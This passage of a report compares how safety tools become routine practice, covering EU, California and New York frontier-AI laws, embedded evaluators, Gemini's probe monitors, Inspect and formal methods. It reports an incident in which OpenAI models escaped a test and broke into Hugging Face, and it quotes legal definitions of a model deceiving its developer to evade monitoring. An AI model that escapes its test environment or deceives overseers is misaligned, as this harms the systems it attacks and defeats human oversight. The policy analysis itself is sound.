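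A company that signs the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders assess its model for systemic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Access to activations matters for interpretability tools because evaluators can't run a probe through a chat window alone.

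SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

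The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved no third-party evaluators can apparently satisfy that clause by saying so. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

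New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and must report incidents much sooner than in California. The state's financial regulator can also write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

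| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Testing | Model evaluation, with outside evaluators for most signatories | Whatever the company's framework promises | The same |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
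| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What it specifies | A process and some methods | A published process | A published process |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the Californian one.

### Promises the company writes itself

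None of these rules names a tool such as Inspect or sets a score that a model must reach. DO-178C does not prescribe a method either, but an aircraft maker gets certification credit only for evidence that its code meets the requirements. California and New York let each company set its own requirements.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to delay any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 55%, and the developer releases it anyway. Under SB 53, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. If it had set the limit at 60%, the release would have been lawful. If it had promised only to "consider" hacking ability, the state would struggle to prove a breach. A developer can also change its limit later if it publishes the revised framework with a justification within 30 days.

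This gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's demand for detail may counter that incentive, and so may comparison between companies, since a vague framework looks bad next to a specific one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also gives developers a template to follow. It draws mainly on the EU Code, but also on SB 53 and companies' own earlier policies.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

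In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not enforce it until August, and it is debatable whether the break-in was serious enough to qualify.

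California's definition is also narrow. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

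Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so only the last of the four definitions could apply. That definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion. New York uses the same four definitions, and its shorter deadline applies only to events that meet one of them.

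California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed.

### Delays and federal pre-emption

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has postponed another part of the AI Act, on "high-risk" uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*), but this delay does not affect the duties of frontier developers.

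The American state laws are less secure. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Congress could go further and override them. A House proposal from June would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

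Neither was law by mid-November, when Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. SB 53 applies except where federal law overrides it, and California can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's.

### Have system cards changed?

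SB 53 is unlikely to change system cards much, because the largest developers were already publishing them and the law accepts them as they are. xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 already drew on outside testers. Its card for Grok 4.6, which came out after SB 53 took effect, names harnesses from several outside companies. The law may have encouraged xAI to name its testers, but a more capable model also needs more tests, and we can't separate the two causes using one company's cards.

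Companies also changed their tests and safeguards for other reasons before their duties under EU law began. OpenAI did so after the sycophancy failure, and Anthropic did so under its own safety policy.

The revenue threshold in SB 53 would allow a fairer test, since smaller frontier developers don't have to report on outside evaluators. Suppose the share of cards that mention an outside evaluator rose from 50% to 80% among large developers after January 2026, and from 30% to 55% among smaller ones. The smaller companies improved by 25 points without the requirement, so the law could explain only about 5 of the large companies' 30 points. But there are so few frontier developers that one or two cards could create a gap of that size.

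### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, much the same access as its own staff, though no law required it to. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

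OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. Unlike banks, which cannot dismiss their examiners, these companies chose their evaluators and could presumably let the agreements lapse. Still, an evaluator who works alongside the staff can notice problems that a company would not think to mention in a system card.

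The laws may have influenced the companies indirectly. Illinois had passed a law in July requiring outside audits, the EU's enforcement powers had taken effect in August, and a company that expects inspections may prefer to choose some inspectors early. But the Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated, is at least as good an explanation. All of this happened within about four months, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most.

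### Companies that the frontier laws don't reach

Most companies that put AI into products never train a model close to the size these laws cover. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 developers who reuse other people's models. Eight said they relied on the model's supplier to have followed good safety practice, and only five mentioned looking up information about the model's safety. One tested a language model by picking questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Another described disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility. Rules inside a company can still constrain developers, though. A third developer said of the legal and compliance teams, "if they say no, I just stop".

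The researchers also classified 874 reported AI incidents. About 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, such as letting software decide on layoffs without human oversight. The surveyed developers rated such use the least important of eight safety concerns.

Frontier laws could help these developers by improving the documentation available to them. A transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The EU has also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and think its provider's documentation is inadequate.

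Privacy law shows that a mandate can raise developers' awareness over time. In Deng and colleagues' review, all four studies that compared developers' priorities found privacy at the top, and European developers often traced their awareness of it to the EU's data protection law. But many people still lack the skills they need, and more than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lacked the expertise for the safety or ethics work expected of them. In finance, hiring and healthcare, companies formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone qualified to run them. Some developers applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant.

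The review describes these problems better than it identifies their causes, because most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Much of the apparent progress comes from comparing different people in different years. However, one researcher returned in 2023 to 26 people interviewed in 2020, and they too felt that companies were taking AI ethics more seriously.

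### Process rules or paperwork?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The recent history of safety tools supports this. If lawmakers in 2024 had required companies to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, Google would have had to keep using them even after simple probes turned out to work better. Microsoft could replace Static Driver Verifier with CodeQL in its rules for drivers because it wrote those rules itself, but amending a statute takes much longer.

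Critics reply that a company can publish a process without following it. The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers obey their own frameworks. Deng and colleagues found that people inside companies also worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise. The rules on explaining credit refusals have a related weakness, because a plausible list of reasons may satisfy them.

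Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits by independent third parties, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from the industry. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Department of Commerce license organisations to assess developers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill.

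The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure to carry out such audits credibly. The profession is young, but that is a weak reason to wait, since few people will train as auditors before anyone has to hire them. Requiring audits would create demand for auditors, much as Britain's Ministry of Defence created users for formal methods. The more serious limitation is that Illinois auditors check a company against its own standards, so a company with a weak framework can pass.

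The critics have the better case against the current laws in California and New York, but naming specific tools in the laws would not fix the problem. Lawmakers also can't simply copy the railway and aviation rules, which require evidence that an independent assessor will accept, because there is no agreed measure of when a general-purpose model is safe enough. Until there is, they can require independent audits and more specific promises from developers.

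### Verdict

| Practice | People who did not devise it use it | It happens by default | Its result can change a decision | Someone pays for upkeep | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards at the largest developers | Yes | Yes, with each major release | Yes, customers and regulators can act on them, though the company has usually decided to release the model | Yes, the developers | Crossed |
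| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, several organisations | Not yet established | Yes, published findings can put pressure on the company | Only while the agreements last | Partly crossed |
| Safety documentation at companies that reuse models | Yes | No, it varies by team | Sometimes, where compliance staff can stop a project | Often too few staff | Partly crossed |

If Congress overrode the state laws, the largest companies would probably keep publishing system cards, because they were doing so before the laws required it. But they would no longer risk a penalty for breaking the promises in their frameworks.

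## What the cases share and where they differ

AI companies published system cards before any law required them, but they might not run monitors on their models if their own safety policies hadn't called for safeguards. The table compares the main tools from the nine cases. The years run from the first publication, or from the start of the project if that is clearer, to routine use in at least one organisation.

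| Tool | Verdict | Years to routine use | Who shielded it | Mandate | Cost of using it | Who wanted the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B method | Crossed | About 10 | RATP, French railways, INRETS | The customer chose the method | Rare skills, and thousands of proofs that people had to finish | The metro operator |
| Astrée | Crossed | 27 from the theory, 3 from the first work on the tool | École Normale Supérieure, Airbus | Regulators require evidence, not the tool | Tuning, then resolving alarms | Engineers responsible for verification |
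| Static Driver Verifier | Crossed by 2009, now partly | 9 | Microsoft Research | Internal quality gate, then Windows certification | Little per driver, once Microsoft had written the rules | The Windows team |
| Infer | Crossed | About 13 from the theory | Universities, a startup, then Facebook | None | 15 to 20 minutes of computing per change | Developers with code under review |
| TLA+ | Partly crossed | Not reached | Enthusiasts at Amazon | None | Two to three weeks to learn | Designers of risky services |
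| AI-written proofs | Partly crossed | Not reached | AI companies, ARIA | None | Computing, and experts to check specifications | Security and cryptography teams |
| Neural network verifiers | Stalled | Not reached in 9 | Public research and defence funders | None | Computing, and a precise property to prove | Mainly researchers |
| SHAP | Crossed in part of credit risk | 2 | University researchers | The law requires reasons, not the tool | Very little | Model builders, risk analysts |
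| RLHF | Crossed | 5 | OpenAI, DeepMind | None | Paid raters and extra computing | Product teams |
| Probes in Gemini | Crossed | 10 | Google DeepMind | Company policy requires safeguards | Very little computing, but retraining for each model | Staff responsible for preventing misuse |
| Interpretability libraries | Stalled | Not reached in 4 | Grants, volunteers | None | A few lines of code, and access to the model's parameters | Researchers |
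| Inspect | Crossed at Apollo and METR | 2 | AISI | Policies and laws require tests, not the tool | Moving old tests | Evaluation teams |
| System cards | Crossed | At most 6 | AI companies | Voluntary at first, then laws | Staff time | Mainly outsiders |

### Faster than the old estimate

Seven of the nine tools that moved into routine engineering took ten years or less, while the fastest technology in Redwine and Riddle's sample took eleven. Part of the difference is that Redwine and Riddle timed adoption across a whole profession, and a single organisation can adopt a tool much sooner.

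SHAP and Inspect were fast even allowing for this. Each took about two years in total, whereas in the old sample, according to Locklear, the phase in which developers apply a technology to real problems and stabilise it took at least three years alone.

The starting date matters just as much, as Astrée's two figures show. RLHF took ten years counted from the 2012 work it built on, and Inspect took six counted from EleutherAI's harness. Both are under eleven years, so the old range looks too long for AI tools, probably because people can copy software for free and because several of these tools serve small professions. However, Pfleeger criticised Redwine and Riddle for putting processes, standards and products in one sample, and the table has the same weakness because it puts a training method next to a kind of document.

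### Five explanations

The chipmaker STMicroelectronics is a good test of whether mandates drive adoption, because it used the same method with and apparently without one. It first used Event-B, an extension of the B method, to get secure smartcard chips certified under the Common Criteria, a security standard that required formal methods at its higher levels. A follow-up project used Event-B to produce the chip design itself, which apparently no certifier had asked for. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that the resulting design was easier to analyse than a handmade one and passed its tests, but that the approach did not catch on. Engineers had to describe the chip at dozens of levels of detail, and the work occupied the toolmaker's best people. The mandate probably explains the different outcomes, although the second project was also more laborious. RLHF fits this explanation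 worst, because nobody required it.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether tools come into routine use because they need less time or computing. Gemini's probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a monitor and took far less computing to run, and Google put them into production. Railway engineers saw a similar gain with track data. In the early 2000s they needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand. Once they had written the rules in B's mathematical language, a computer could do it in minutes. Neural network verifiers fit this explanation least well, because they have become far faster without coming into routine use.

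Infer is the best evidence that fit with existing work matters, because Facebook's developers ignored its overnight reports but acted on its comments during code review. The B method fits this pattern worst, because it entered routine engineering even though it required companies to write their software in a new way.

RLHF and randomized smoothing both change a model's behavior to make it safer, but RLHF also improved the product, while smoothing made it worse. Only RLHF came into routine use, which suggests that improving the product helps a method get adopted, though the two methods also address very different problems. The probes fit this pattern least well, because an ordinary user notices them only when they block a harmless request.

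Having one organisation that reliably pays for a tool seems to matter more than sharing the work of maintaining it. The evidence for sharing comes from comparing Inspect with Vivaria, the framework that METR built for itself. Both run agents through tests, but several organisations maintain Inspect, and METR is replacing Vivaria with it. The interpretability libraries are the strongest counterexample, since they also have many contributors but have not moved beyond research. Even Inspect's collection of ready-made tests ran short of money.

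### Was any factor necessary or sufficient?

None of the five factors was necessary, since for each one at least one tool became routine without it. Infer did so without shared upkeep, and the B method did so while it was still expensive. None of the factors was sufficient either. Amazon's engineers used TLA+ to find serious bugs and make bold optimisations, which clearly improved the product, but teams still choose whether to use it. SHAP fits easily into data scientists' Python code, but its use is still optional outside credit risk. The car industry's safety standard and the railway standards both recommend formal methods, but in 2020 B's toolmaker found that these methods had spread little beyond railways.

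*Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, that toolmaker's own paper, says industry adopts formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make a process about ten times faster. Its examples are the smartcards, Line 14 and the track data. This reasonably describes selling to regulated companies, but it doesn't explain Infer, which was adopted without meeting any of the three conditions.

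A better predictor may be whether the organisation paying for the early work planned to use the tool on its own products or in its own tests. RATP, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and AISI all did. Airbus worked closely on Astrée from early on. Mauborgne traces the tool to 2001, when Airbus was planning a larger aircraft with much more software and worried about the cost of testing it. By contrast, Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries covered mostly other people's code, and the maintainers of that code have no obvious way to pay for the next round of proofs.

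SHAP, which came from a university, is an exception to this pattern. The pattern is also partly circular, because a tool counts as routine only if someone pays for its upkeep and can act on its results. But RATP and OpenAI had committed themselves years before their tools met those conditions, so the definition can't explain the whole pattern.

Personal contact also recurs across the cases. Pfleeger cites research that found it to be the most common and effective way to transfer a technology. A study of NASA in the same paper found that most successful transfers happened outside the channels NASA had set up for them. Infer's developers joined Facebook when it bought their startup, TransformerLens's developer advised the Gemini probe project, and Inspect's developers added features for Apollo overnight. The effect of personal contact is hard to separate from the other explanations, because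 a company that badly wants a result will also hire the people who can produce it.

### What a mandate does when no tool is ready

Mandates had clearer effects when engineers already had a tool that worked. Microsoft's researchers cut SLAM's false alarms for one class of drivers from 25.7% to under 4% before the Windows team made the tool compulsory. If the team had required the earlier version, driver developers would have spent much of their time investigating false alarms.

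With railway data, the practice also came before the recommendation. Engineers had been using formal checks since 2003, and *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) cites a French report from 2020 that recommended formal-proof tools, among others, for assessing data in the European train control system. System cards also came before the laws that require them.

When no workable tool exists, a mandate is more likely to produce paperwork, such as the fairness tests that companies in finance and hiring run without qualified staff. Europe's aviation guidance on neural networks has not brought verifiers into routine use. Rule-makers may also weaken a requirement, as when a later version of the Common Criteria raised the level at which formal methods became compulsory, so fewer products needed them.

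A mandate can still help a tool that is nearly ready. AI companies' safety policies required safeguards before anyone had a monitor that used little compute and worked on long prompts, but researchers had been training probes for years and had a specific problem left to solve. The British Ministry of Defence took a larger risk when it required formal methods. Lawmakers who require audits of AI companies are taking a risk somewhere between the two, because evaluators exist but are few.

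### What the tools lost in crossing

Engineers adopted several tools for narrower purposes than their inventors intended. Google uses probes, originally a way to study a network's layers, to flag suspicious prompts. RLHF became a way to make chatbots helpful, and RacerD reports likely data races instead of proving there are none.

Narrowing a tool's scope doesn't always weaken its guarantee. Astrée was restricted to one family of control programs but kept its guarantee, so Airbus can say that a whole class of errors is absent. Facebook can't say this, because RacerD offers no guarantee. Both tools improved safety, because they helped the companies find or rule out errors faster than they otherwise could have.

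RLHF is harder to judge because it left open how people can supervise work they don't understand. Its commercial success on tasks people can evaluate may also have reduced the pressure to solve that problem, and OpenAI disbanded its team working on it.

The B method, by contrast, widened as routine use showed engineers what their original proofs had left out. A presentation from Atelier B describes train-control software that engineers had copied from an older wired system and proved completely correct, but the train could not stop precisely at the station because the specification was wrong. Experiences like this led B's developers to model whole systems as well as software. For New York's subway, they wrote a set of models, each a page or two long, to show why the whole signalling system is safe. A second New York project took half the effort because engineers could reuse the models.

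### Criticisms of niche theory

Strategic niche management explains the B method and Inspect well, but its founders came to doubt how much protected experiments can achieve. Schot and Geels quote a 2002 book in which several of them admit they were "certainly over-optimistic" about using the theory to bring about large technological change. The experiments they had studied were mostly isolated events. Companies took part without changing their strategies or investing much more afterwards, and the expected chain of improvement and wider use took five years or longer. Results also changed people's expectations less than the founders had assumed.

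Schot and Geels reply that a series of projects is a better unit to study than a single project, because a failed project can contribute to the next if somebody carries the lessons over. Shell carried lessons between Dutch solar power projects in the late 1990s by taking part in most of them. But competing companies may prefer to keep their lessons to themselves. This is an obstacle for AI monitors, because Google published its probes' error rates on test data but not their performance in the live product.

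Hommels, Peters and Bijker objected in *Techno therapy or nurtured niches* (2007) that innovations need early exposure to risk. Geels and Schot replied in *Comment on 'Techno therapy or nurtured niches?' by Hommels et al* (2007) that niche management deals with socially desirable technologies that must compete with established systems and often don't fit existing infrastructure, habits or rules.

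The cases support both sides, because "protection" can mean freedom from having to earn money or freedom from demanding users. RATP and OpenAI did not require their researchers to earn money, and the work would probably not have started if they had. Shielding researchers from demanding users did more harm. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders went on for months without a practical test, whereas Facebook's developers ignored the Infer team's reports, which led the team to correct its approach. A funder can pay for years of unprofitable work and still require that someone outside the team use the results.

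Funding also can't make up for an unsolved technical problem. David Delmas of Airbus coordinated a project, with €517,939 of public money, to extend Astrée to programs that run several tasks at once. The project had the same laboratory and customer as the original tool, but the extended version still raised many alarms because tasks that interrupt each other are much harder to analyse.

A deeper problem is that the theory can explain almost any outcome. Schot and Geels list dilemmas for policymakers, with good advice on both sides of each:

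- Protect a new technology so that it can improve, but not for so long that it becomes a white elephant.
- Work with established companies because they have resources, and with outsiders because they have new ideas.
- Stick to the vision, and adjust it to circumstances.

Inspect's supporters can attribute its success to AISI protecting it for the right length of time, or its failure to protection that was too short or too long. Schot and Geels present the list as a way to recognise hard choices, not as a set of recipes, and report that well-designed experiments tended to have better outcomes. But at the time of their review, researchers had used the theory almost entirely to explain past cases, and Hommels and her co-authors acknowledged the same about their own method and niche management.

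Niche theory would be more convincing if it made predictions that could fail. It does imply that ARIA's toolkit will fall out of use after the programme ends in 2027 unless a company depends on it or the rules change in its favour. If volunteers keep the toolkit in routine use without either, the theory will have been wrong about an important case.

Empowering, which *What is protective space* describes as the least developed of the theory's three functions, does help to tell the cases apart. Nearly every tool in the table had some shielding and improved over time, including the ones that stalled. Most of those that reached routine engineering also had someone who built them into a company's procedures or changed the rules in their favour. Neural network verifiers have had years of funding and an annual competition, but no comparable advocate inside a company that sells a product.

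### What nine cases can't settle

Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because no two tools differ in only one respect. Some of the verdicts also depend on judgement. Counting TLA+ as routine at Amazon, for example, would add one more tool that became routine without a mandate.

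The selection of cases favours successes because tools that nobody adopted seldom leave a history. People who describe a successful tool also tend to leave out how uncertain it once looked. Much of the evidence about the B method comes from the company that sells the tool for it, although that company also described its failed chip project. Without that account, Event-B's record in chips would look like a series of successful certifications.

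A larger sample would have its own problems. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022) analysed 4,354 patents that cite 1,690 research papers, and surveyed 475 authors of highly cited or award-winning work. That is a much broader sample than nine cases, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the idea, only 26% of the authors replied, and the survey was again limited to papers that had done well.

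Secrecy can distort the verdicts in both directions. A defence company may run a neural network verifier before every release without telling anyone, which would make the verdict of "stalled" wrong. A company may also announce a monitor and later quietly turn it off. Outsiders know about Gemini's probes because Google chose to publish a paper, but they know much less about what its competitors run.

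Finally, niche theory grew out of research on energy and transport, but it has been useful elsewhere. *Exploring dynamics and strategies of niche protection* (2014) applied it to the monitoring of HIV treatments and of a pandemic flu vaccination, and found that protection depended partly on how well supporters countered opponents' stories. The theory also allows for a company sheltering its own invention. Schot and Geels note that an early example was a research programme on the Stirling engine inside Philips.

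Software, however, is easier to adopt than cars or power stations, and its adoption is harder to rely on. An electric car needs chargers, mechanics and a new factory, so protection has to last until all of these exist. A company can install Inspect in an afternoon and remove it just as quickly.
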